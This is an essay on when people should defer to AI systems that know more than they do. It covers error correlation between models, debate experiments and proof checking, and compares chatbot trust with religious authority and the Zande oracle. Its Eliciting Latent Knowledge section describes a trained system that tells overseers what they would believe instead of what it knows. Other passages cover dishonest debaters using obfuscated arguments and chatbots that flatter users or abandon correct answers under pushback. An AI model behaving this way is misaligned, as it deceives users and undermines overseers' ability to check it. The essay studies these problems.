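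If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of its answer. To override it, she needs reasons on that particular question that favor the other answer by more than 19 to 1. A hunch about monetary policy won't be that strong. But if she can see people leaving the bakery across the road with bread, her evidence is easily strong enough to reject the AI's answer that it is closed, even though she is right only 65 percent of the time on average.

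The result assumes that the user's and the AI's errors are independent, which is often doubtful because AI systems learn from text that people wrote and may pick up the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, the user is wrong about everything the AI is wrong about, and about many other things. The AI is then right whenever they disagree but only about 93 percent of the time when they agree, so her agreement, not her disagreement, is a slight warning sign.

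### Knowing where the source is weak

The third step of the track-record argument assumes that a judge who is less reliable than the AI overall is also less reliable when she disagrees with it. That doesn't follow, because an AI with an average accuracy of 95 percent may still be very unreliable on some questions.

Suppose the AI is right only 40 percent of the time on 5 percent of questions, perhaps those about local rules that changed last month. To keep the same 95 percent average, it must be right about 97.9 percent of the time on the rest. If the user identifies exactly the questions the AI handles badly and answers them herself, still with 65 percent accuracy, her overall accuracy rises to 96.25 percent. This is higher than the AI's, even though she has learned nothing new about the subject.

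She has to be very good at spotting the bad questions. Correctly flagging a bad question and answering it herself raises her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, from 40 to 65 percent, but flagging a good question by mistake lowers it by about 33 points, from 97.9 to 65 percent. Flagging therefore improves her accuracy only if at least 57 percent of her flags are correct, compared with the 5 percent that would be correct if she flagged questions at random.

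Even a user who seems skilled at this could easily fall short. Suppose she catches 80 percent of the bad questions and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the good ones. Because there are nineteen times as many good questions, fewer than three in ten of her flags are correct. Her accuracy drops to about 92.9 percent, and she would have done better by accepting everything. To break even at the same catch rate, she could wrongly flag no more than about 3 percent of the good questions.

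Doubting the AI is much less risky when the user can take a flagged question to a better source than herself. Suppose that instead of answering it, she asks a human specialist who is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of question. A mistaken flag now lowers her chance of a right answer by only about 8 points and a correct one raises it by 50, so flagging improves her accuracy if just 14 percent of the flags are correct. With the same imperfect flags, she now gets 96.25 percent of questions right, the same as with perfect flags when she had to answer alone.

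These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the most useful skill for someone who depends on a better-informed source is recognizing where that source is weak. She can do this without being able to answer the question herself. For example, she may know that a bus timetable changed on Monday without knowing when the bus now leaves. I think Lange's conditions are best used to find these weak spots. His first, that the question is outside the system's field, is probably the easiest for a layperson to recognize.

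An overall accuracy score doesn't help much in deciding whether to defer to a source on a particular question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that expertise covers a broad field, while authority varies from question to question. A good historian who has no well-founded belief about a particular treaty has no authority on it, even though she is still an expert. Outsiders find this kind of gap harder to detect than a lack of expertise. *Facing AI* (2023) argues that laypeople lack reliable signs even for identifying the relevant experts. For an AI system, a user would need to know its record on similar questions, and in many fields nobody has collected it.

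### Should you defer about right and wrong?

Many people would feel uneasy about deferring to an AI system on ethical questions even if we had somehow established that it answered them correctly 95 percent of the time.

Consider a woman whose mother has dementia and wants to stay in her own home. She asks an AI how likely her mother is to have a serious fall in the next year. Few people would object if she took its word for that. She then asks whether she should move her mother into a care home against her mother's wishes, and the AI says yes. If she does it, and the only reason she can give is that the AI said so, something seems to have gone wrong even if the answer was correct.

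One explanation for the unease is that she can't know the AI is reliable, because ethics has no agreed answers to test it against. This is a serious problem in real life, but it can't be the whole explanation if people remain uneasy when told to assume the AI is reliable.

Another is that she has a moral belief without the understanding that should go with it. Hills allows that people can get moral knowledge by taking someone's word, but she thinks moral understanding matters more. Zagzebski defends deference but agrees that an authority's word alone can't provide such understanding. The daughter couldn't explain the decision to her mother, and she wouldn't know what to do if her mother got a little better or a cousin offered to move in. The 95 percent figure doesn't measure any of this, only the share of answers that are right.

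But acting rightly matters as well as understanding, especially when a mistake would harm somebody else. Suppose a slave owner in 1800 respects the judgment of an abolitionist friend but can't quite follow her arguments. He should free his slaves on her word, because they would remain enslaved while he tried to understand for himself why slavery is wrong. This is a strong reason to think that moral deference is sometimes right, and even required, when the source is reliable. Deference may be a second-best way to reach a moral belief, but it is much better than doing something terrible.

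Philosophers also disagree about what a moral expert would be. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, 2024) examines three accounts, which treat the moral expert as an epistemic authority, a skilled agent, or both. If moral expertise mostly means reaching true moral beliefs, an AI system could in principle have something very like it, but it is a less obvious candidate if expertise means skill in acting well, since a chatbot has never had to care for a parent or keep an inconvenient promise.

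*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) reports a user study in which trust in automation was a primary factor in how far people treated AI as an authority. In ethically sensitive contexts, people's moral attitudes influenced how much they deferred. At least some people therefore seem to treat ethical questions differently from other questions, though this doesn't tell us whether they should.

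Political questions raise a further problem because the answers bind people who never agreed to defer. If a minister cuts a benefit because an AI system recommended it, she may have excellent grounds for believing the recommendation, but the people who lose the money can still demand a justification addressed to them. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* examines whether an official's good grounds for relying on a machine learning system carry over to the public. It applies the principle of public justification, roughly the idea that a state should be able to justify its rules to those who have to live under them, and concludes that these grounds face a series of problems. *Facing AI* also warns that deference to AI could cause political harms.

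Deferring to an AI on the facts and deciding the values ourselves seems a sensible compromise, but the AI can still influence our decisions through which facts it reports. A voter could accept a reliable AI's estimate of what a tariff will do to prices, then decide for herself whether keeping a steelworks open is worth the higher prices. But if the AI lists the tariff's effects on prices, jobs and exports and leaves out its effect on farmers in a poorer country, it has influenced her decision even if every fact it lists is correct.

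## How can people check a system that knows more than they do?

To defer to a source only where it is reliable, people need a way to tell where it is reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could do this when two experts disagree and she can't judge the subject herself. He thought she might have five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their ability (including any degrees and licenses), whether either has a motive to mislead her, and how often each has been right before.

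Goldman was partly replying to Hardwig, who had called this kind of trust at least partly blind. Goldman answers that a layperson may have no access to an expert's reasons and still have good reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. All five kinds of evidence exist in some form for AI systems, though some are easier to get for a chatbot than for a cardiologist, and others are much weaker.

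### Testing it on known answers

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that she can check it without understanding the subject, because some questions that only experts can answer become easy later. In 2001, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose her engine can tell whether it runs after the repair. Many successes like these are unlikely to be lucky guesses, since there are so many wrong ways to fix an engine.

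A chatbot's accuracy is much easier to test than that of two opposing expert witnesses, whose past records a juror can't check. Suppose someone checks 300 of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If the chatbot were wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent. When a check finds no mistakes, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would therefore take about 3,000 answers without a mistake.

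That limit applies only to questions like the ones she sampled. If all 300 were about the dates of battles, she has learned very little about the causes of wars, and judging whether a new question is similar enough may take some expertise. A random sample can also miss rare failures. If the chatbot gets one question in a thousand wrong, perhaps those about a particular group of drugs, there is a 74 percent chance that the 300 will include none of them.

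Companies also replace their models often. Goldman says laypeople can infer that a proven expert's students are probably good too, but a new model can be better than the old one overall and still be worse at particular tasks. Someone could ask the new model the same 300 questions, but this only works if it hasn't learned the answers from the earlier test.

The biggest gap is that some questions never become easy to check. People can check a predicted eclipse by looking at the sky on the day, but no similar observation can check an explanation of what caused the First World War.

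### Asking several models

When people can't check an answer themselves, they can ask a few chatbots and see whether they agree. If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in 1,000. If they all fail on the same questions, all three will be wrong on one in 10.

Goldman describes the extreme case as a guru with slavish followers. Suppose the guru has made a claim, and a follower then agrees. Her agreement is extra evidence only if she was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one:

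P(follower agrees | guru makes the claim and it is true) > P(follower agrees | guru makes the claim and it is false)

A slavish follower agrees with the guru whether he is right or wrong. The probability that she agrees is 1 in both cases, so her agreement is no evidence that he is right, and neither is the agreement of a thousand followers like her. Goldman points out that this can also be true of a follower who isn't slavish. If she accepts 40 percent of the guru's true claims and 40 percent of his false ones, her agreement still isn't evidence for what he says.

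Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's examples don't support it. The principle could fail when a follower has chosen her guru carefully, because her choice is then some evidence that he is reliable. This doesn't help much with two copies of the same model, because neither chose the other.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

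Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. The formula the researchers use for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is:

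n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For these three models, that gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. On a second dataset, on response safety, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly below the models' average accuracy of 71 percent.

Some of the correlation may come from bad answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong on it, and this matters most for models that make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the labels hardly affected the correlation, but they tested much weaker models.

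A second model's opinion still helps when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, but much less than if the errors were independent. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are right 98.8 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, that figure falls to 93.4 percent.

Other measurements vary a lot:

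| Study | What it compared | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Models answering legal questions | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions | Average error correlation of 0.77 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) | Several models on 62 tasks | Correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but about 0.90 among a group of other models |

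In the law study, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user can't tell which one. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

The forecasting figure probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If one forecaster always says 60 percent and another always says 40, their errors have a correlation of 1, even though their forecasts never match. The low figure for Claude and Gemini is encouraging, but it measures how far responses deviated from a standard of "fidelity", which may not be the same as counting wrong answers.

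*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the wrong answers models share with how tempting each wrong option is. Two models may give the same wrong answer to a trick question without having much else in common. The reason they agree matters to someone trying to explain the errors, but not to a user who has just received the same wrong answer from both.

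Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed a project in which 53 people put difficult science and mathematics questions to models 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the figure for a current model could be much lower. Caution is still warranted, because a model can repeat the same misconception each time it answers.

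Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement for checking their answers. If two chatbots give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however similar their training was. Lange counts disagreement from a comparably reliable source as a reason to reconsider, and this is probably the easiest of his conditions to test.

### Credentials and motives

Goldman treats degrees and licenses as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a standard test. A doctor's exam result is evidence of more than the ability to pass exams because she has also spent years with patients, but a model's score comes without that background.

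Sometimes one model grades another's answers, which is a problem when the model being graded knows more than the grader. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in their study of correlated errors, each judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It also underrated stronger models because it marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A human examiner who relied only on her own answers would have the same trouble grading a student who knew more than she did.

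Motives are easier for a layperson to assess. Goldman cites a finding that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can take account of that without knowing anything about cancer. She can be similarly careful when a chatbot recommends its maker's products, and outside auditors may be able to look for less obvious bias.

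Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a second expert from the field will have it too. AI companies all want people to keep using their chatbots, so someone who suspects a chatbot is flattering her won't necessarily find out by asking a competing one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The remaining kind of evidence is the argument itself, which Goldman says can help a listener in two ways. She may be able to judge for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. If she can't, she may still notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other never manages to reply, and infer that the first knows more.

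Alvin Goldman warns that a quick, smooth speaker may just be well practiced. In a footnote, he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay a lot for a good manner. Manner is an even poorer guide with chatbots, since all of them are quick and smooth.

In mathematics, people can use a simple program to check a proof from a system that knows more than they do. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. For instance, one rule says that if you have proved A, and have proved that A implies B, you may conclude B. An AI system can use any method to find the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. This requires no mathematical insight, and the check is the same whether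 a person or an AI system wrote the proof. People have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect, and the computer it runs on.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0, because the result can't be negative. Dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0, by convention. These choices are convenient for programmers, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove.

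A worse mistake is to include assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion, and the theorem will be true but useless.

Even after Lean has checked a proof, a person who knows the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. She should also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is far less work than reading the proof, especially when the proof is a thousand pages long and the statement takes up half a page. Because it saves so much checking, a Lean proof adds a lot to AI-written manuscripts like the 722 that OpenAI released.

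Most questions can't be stated in Lean. For example, nobody knows how to write "Germany's military planning made the war likely" in a form that a proof checker could verify.

### Debates in front of a judge who knows less

For questions like that, some researchers want AI systems to check each other's arguments. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognize a flaw once it has been pointed out, not find it herself. The proposal works only if it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

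"AI Safety via Debate" reports a toy experiment in which the judge was a simple program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

Debate experiments with people have mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters can read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Alicia Parrish and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt. Judges read short written arguments for both answers, followed in some cases by a round of rebuttals, but people did about as well without any arguments.

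Longer exchanges have worked better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues compared debates between humans with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters and let them quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotes were real. Human judges got 88 percent of the questions right, compared with 60 percent when they had no help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the honest side more.

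But a judge who can't read the story lacks only access to it. She could read it in an hour and answer the question herself, and a real quote from it is strong evidence. A judge who couldn't follow the subject even with all the evidence in front of her has a different problem. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Judges did clearly better with debate than on their own when they couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden.

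In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged controversial claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI systems debated the claims than after a single system gave advice. Although controversial, the claims were factual and had accepted answers, which the researchers needed to score people's judgments.

Debate has at least two other weaknesses. If both debaters share a misconception, neither will bring it up, and research on correlated errors suggests that this could happen often. A dishonest debater can also make an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after seeing human debaters run into it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate that avoids the problem in theory, at least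 for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in how likely each step is. Even if the honest side can win in theory, a trained model may not play honestly, and a human judge may not follow the rules.

### Telling it that it is wrong

Most users don't have a second AI system trained to argue with the first, but they can argue with the first one themselves. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users do this by asking 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then replying to each answer with a prepared objection. Some objections were mild ("I don't think that's quite right") and others were strong ("That's completely false"). The researchers collected 32,340 responses.

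The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of responses, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 percent. They were polite or agreeable to the user in 85 percent of responses. A third of responses included an apology, and in 59 percent of those the models kept their claim unchanged, so a user who reads "I apologize" as an admission of error will often be mistaken.

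GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of responses, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. Larger models didn't consistently keep their claims more often than small ones.

A good model should almost certainly have held firm on factual questions, since about 96 percent of the first answers were right and the objections contained no new evidence. Because so few first answers were wrong, the study can't show whether models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is what a user would most like to know. If they give up both equally often, arguing with them doesn't help a user tell which answers are right.

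Even if models drop wrong answers more readily than right ones when challenged, the results could easily mislead. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and, when challenged, drops 60 percent of its wrong answers but only 10 percent of its right ones. Because right answers are so much more common, 76 percent of the answers it drops will have been right. The error rate among the answers it keeps falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

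Asking for something that can be checked elsewhere probably helps more. In the study, models mostly supported their answers with reasoning and named a specific source in only 12 percent of responses. They referred users to someone else more often when the question was practical. After a user objected to health advice, 57 percent of responses recommended an outside authority, such as a doctor.

These numbers are less precise than they look because a language model classified the responses. The classifier agreed with a human expert on what had happened to the claim 71 percent of the time, about as often as two human experts agreed with each other. Most disagreements were about how much a model had softened its claim, so the figures for whether it kept or dropped the claim are more reliable.

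### Exchanging estimates until they match

People might learn more from disagreeing with an AI system if the exchange followed set rules. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth describe one such exchange in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024). Suppose a doctor and an AI system are both estimating how likely a patient is to return to the hospital within a month. The system has processed thousands of records, and the doctor has talked to the patient. The system's first estimate is 70 percent. The doctor takes this into account and says 40 percent. The system then revises its estimate, and they continue until the two numbers are close. Neither has to give reasons. In another version, the doctor gives no number and only says which treatment she would now choose.

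This builds on a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976, which shows that two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have seen different evidence. Nobody is perfectly rational, so Collina and colleagues require only a kind of calibration. Each party's estimates have to match the results, including among just the cases in which the other party had just given a particular number. For instance, of the patients for whom the doctor said 40 percent right after the system said 70, about 40 percent should return.

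This is enough to stop large disagreements from lasting. Among those patients, 40 percent is the true average, so the doctor's estimate is better than the system's. The usual way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. On that score, moving from the system's 70 percent to the doctor's 40 percent reduces the average error by 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Someone who always says 50 percent has an average error of 0.25, and an error can't fall below zero, so from there only two improvements that large are possible. Large disagreements must therefore end quickly in most cases, and the final estimate is at least about as accurate as either party's first one.

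This result means that someone who knows less than the system can benefit from its knowledge, and the system from hers, without her understanding how it thinks. But the result assumes a long series of similar cases in which both parties eventually learn what happened. It also assumes that the human is calibrated in this demanding way, and few people are. The guarantee applies to the average over many patients and could fail for an individual patient.

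Agreement also doesn't mean that the parties have pooled everything they know. Suppose each of them sees a different one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 50 percent, so they agree immediately and stop, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

Without outcomes, there is nothing to calibrate estimates against. For example, a historian and a chatbot could trade estimates of how much Russia's mobilization contributed to the war until they agreed, but the theorem would give them no reason to think their estimates had become more accurate.

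### What if it says what people would believe anyway?

All these checks are harder to use on a system that has learned what its checkers will accept. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what will happen if it locks a door or moves a robot arm, and its owners watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the owners still see a diamond on the screen. The system may have worked out that the real one is gone, since it predicted everything the thief did. The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on what it has worked out.

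The natural way to teach it is to ask this question in many situations, have people mark the answers, and adjust the system until it gets high marks. The trouble is that two very different systems would do well:

| What happened | What people see on camera | System that reports what it knows | System that says what people would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
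| A thief took it openly | An empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

In the first two cases, the honest system and the system that says what people would conclude give the same answers and get the same marks. In the last, people who trust the camera mark the honest answer wrong and the false one right. Training on cases like this favors the system that says what people would conclude. If the owners leave out every case in which people might be fooled, the marks favor neither system. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because they have the same problem.

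Testing has the same problem. If the people checking the answers had only the camera to rely on, we would expect either system to give three hundred answers without an apparent mistake.

The report warns that training could produce the bad system, but doesn't claim that it always would. One worry is that a system may represent the world very differently from people, so that translating what it knows into human terms is complicated, while predicting what a person would say is comparatively simple. In that case, training could easily find the simpler solution. The report considers many remedies, such as penalizing complicated systems or having other AI systems help people investigate, and tries to describe a situation in which each would fail. Because it looks for the worst case, a remedy that fails its test might still work on the systems companies build.

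Sycophantic chatbots already show a mild version of the problem, but users can sometimes catch them because someone knows the right answer. This gets much harder when the system knows more than everyone who marks its answers. The owners of the vault could open the door and look for the diamond. If a system had learned to give the explanation of the First World War that historians would find most convincing, they would have no similarly direct way to check whether it was true.

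## How does this differ from trust in religious authority?

If an AI system were more knowledgeable than everyone who could check it, people would have to take many of its answers on trust. Critics often compare this to religion, which is reasonable up to a point, since billions of people rely on a scripture, a priest or a community for their beliefs about God, the dead and how to live. But religious authority usually doesn't rest on a record of right answers, and people often want more from it than information.

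### Revelation, office and results

Muslims accept the Qur'an because they believe God revealed it. Catholics give special weight to a pope's teaching because of his office, which he keeps even if he is bad at forecasting the economy. Religious office can survive even serious wrongdoing. In the fourth century the Donatists, a Christian movement in North Africa, held that sacraments from clergy who had given in to persecution were invalid. Augustine replied that the sacraments came from God, so the priest's failings didn't invalidate them, and the Catholic Church sided with him.

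A chatbot holds no religious office, so the best reason to believe it is that it is usually right. Zheng, Law and colleagues report in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that when Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, a public backlash led the site to remove the program's clerical title within two days. The program could presumably answer questions about doctrine just as well without the title.

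Religious figures do sometimes appeal to results. In John's gospel, Jesus tells people who won't take his word to believe because of his works. And many people trust chatbots for reasons that have little to do with results, such as speed and kindness.

Zagzebski thinks religious authority needs no special defense, because the reasons that justify trusting a doctor can also justify trusting a church. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she points out that people have to trust their own faculties before they can check anything, since any check would use those faculties. Other people have much the same faculties, so it would be arbitrary to trust only one's own. Zagzebski would say that a woman is justified in believing what her religious community believes if she conscientiously judges that it will hold up better, when she reflects on it, than whatever she could work out alone.

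One objection is that conscientious Hindus and conscientious Baptists can both meet this standard while believing things that can't all be true. Zagzebski can reply that a justified belief may still be false, and that people disagree just as stubbornly about politics. A more serious objection is that patients can see whether a doctor's treatments work, but churchgoers have no comparable way to check whether God is a Trinity. The same problem arises outside religion, since there is no comparable way to check why the First World War broke out. If Zagzebski's defense works for a church, it also works for somebody who has conscientiously judged that a chatbot understands the war's causes better than she does. That judgment is the weak point, since many chatbot users probably never make it.

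Religious traditions also test claims more than their critics tend to admit. Deuteronomy says that if a prophet's prediction doesn't come true, the message wasn't from God. It also tells people to ignore a prophet whose signs do come true if he tells them to worship other gods. Muslim scholars judged reports of what Muhammad said partly by checking whether the people who had passed each one on were honest, had good memories and could have met one another. The Talmud records the losing side of legal arguments alongside the winning one. People have reported more than 7,000 cures at Lourdes, a Catholic shrine in France, and the Church has recognized only about 70 as miracles.

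Most of these tests assume that the original source is reliable. The scholars who examined reports about Muhammad asked whether he had really said something, because for them that settled whether it was true. An outsider who doubts that assumption will learn little from the tests. They still catch frauds and mistakes, though, and a user who believes whatever her chatbot tells her about ethics has no comparable tests.

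### Asking a chicken

The best-known study of how people keep trusting a source that fails concerns the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s. A Zande man who wanted to know whether a neighbor was bewitching him could consult the poison oracle. Someone gave a chicken a poison called benge and asked the oracle to kill it if the answer was yes. A second chicken then got the poison, and this time the oracle was asked to spare it if the answer was yes. The verdict counted only if one chicken died and the other lived.

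Running the test twice is a sensible precaution, and more checking than many chatbot users do, but it can't show that the oracle is accurate. If benge killed half of all chickens at random, the two results would still be consistent for half of the questions, and those answers would be right no more often than a coin toss.

In *The Stability Of Beliefs*, Polanyi (1952) reports that Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations the Azande could give when the poison oracle's results didn't fit. Someone might have gathered the wrong variety of poison or broken a taboo, or the owners of the forest where the plant grew might have spoiled it in anger. Evans-Pritchard also asked what would happen if someone gave the poison, benge, to a chicken without addressing the oracle first. Nobody knew or cared, because it seemed a pointless waste of good poison. If a European tried it and the chicken died, the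 Azande would say that the death proved it wasn't good benge.

Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought the belief survived for three reasons. People answered each objection by relying on other beliefs that nobody was questioning at that moment, such as a belief in witchcraft. They had extra explanations ready for awkward cases. They also dismissed cases supporting a rival idea, such as that benge is an ordinary poison, one by one as they came up, so there were never enough of them to make the idea look convincing.

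Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs", a passage Robin Horton quotes in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*. Polanyi found the same habits of protecting basic beliefs among Marxists and Freudians, and thought scientists have them too. When a student's experiment contradicts a law of physics, her teacher assumes she made a mistake, and is nearly always right.

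Making excuses for a failure can be reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, some astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan. They never found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both excuses were worth trying because astronomers could look for the planets. The excuse about bad benge is different, since the only sign that the poison was bad was the failure it was supposed to explain.

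Some anthropologists think Evans-Pritchard judged the oracle by the wrong standard. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) discusses the philosopher Peter Winch, who argued that every culture has its own concept of reality, so we should understand Zande thought in its own terms. That seems too generous when the question is whether a particular neighbor did something, because he either did or didn't. But the article makes a better point of its own, that experiments work only if the thing being tested behaves regularly. The Dinka, another African people, believe that Divinity can refuse a sacrifice, so they have no reason to treat one failed sacrifice as evidence that sacrifices never work.

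In many religions, someone who asks God for a job and doesn't get it can consistently think that God heard her and said no. She may be mistaken about God, but she isn't ignoring a failed experiment, as she would be if she kept using a broken thermometer. If a chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, its user can't defend trusting it in the same way, because nobody thinks the chatbot knew the right answer and deliberately gave a wrong one for the user's own good.

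Evans-Pritchard's account of a system that brought order may not fit every oracle, or even the Azande. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts it with more recent studies of witchcraft, which emphasize uncertainty and disorder. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* reports that Mambila diviners, who put yes-or-no questions to spiders, treat contradictory answers as a reason to explore new possibilities. An oracle can also settle an everyday dispute without being right. Evans-Pritchard himself ran his household by the poison oracle for a while and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

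### Do people excuse chatbots in the same way?

Users can excuse a chatbot's mistake by saying that the question was badly worded, the free version isn't as good, the model was performing worse than usual that day, or the next model will fix the problem. Companies provide an excuse in advance by stating in small print that the chatbot can make mistakes.

Most of these excuses are more like the one about Uranus than the one about bad benge, because people can test them. Somebody who blames her wording can ask again more carefully and see whether the answer improves. If she thinks the paid version is better, she can give both versions the same fifty questions with known answers. But this only helps if people run the tests. Suppose she checks 100 answers and finds 20 wrong, but leaves out 18 of those because she decides she asked badly. That leaves 2 mistakes in 82 answers, so she will think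 the chatbot is wrong about 2 percent of the time, when it is wrong 20 percent of the time for someone who asks the way she does.

Nobody seems to have measured how often users do this. Dazed interviewed a woman who uses ChatGPT for tarot readings. The first reading "hit so hard", the second was lukewarm, and she found another "spot on" weeks later. She wondered whether she had found an "unlimited divination algorithm", but she also complained that ChatGPT flatters her too much. This is a single anecdote, and it is unclear what would count as a wrong answer in tarot.

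There is better evidence that people can judge machines too harshly. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. They behaved unlike the Azande. However, they were judging numerical forecasts whose outcomes they could see, and the algorithm didn't apologize, explain its mistakes or remember personal details about them. People may be more forgiving of a chatbot they talk to every day.

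### Is it profound or just hard to follow?

Obscurity normally counts against a speaker. Sperber (2009), in the essay *L'Effet-Gourou* (published in English as *The Guru Effect*), asks why it sometimes counts in the speaker's favor. By "gurus" he mostly means intellectual celebrities such as the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The effect is that readers judge a text to be profound when they have failed to understand it.

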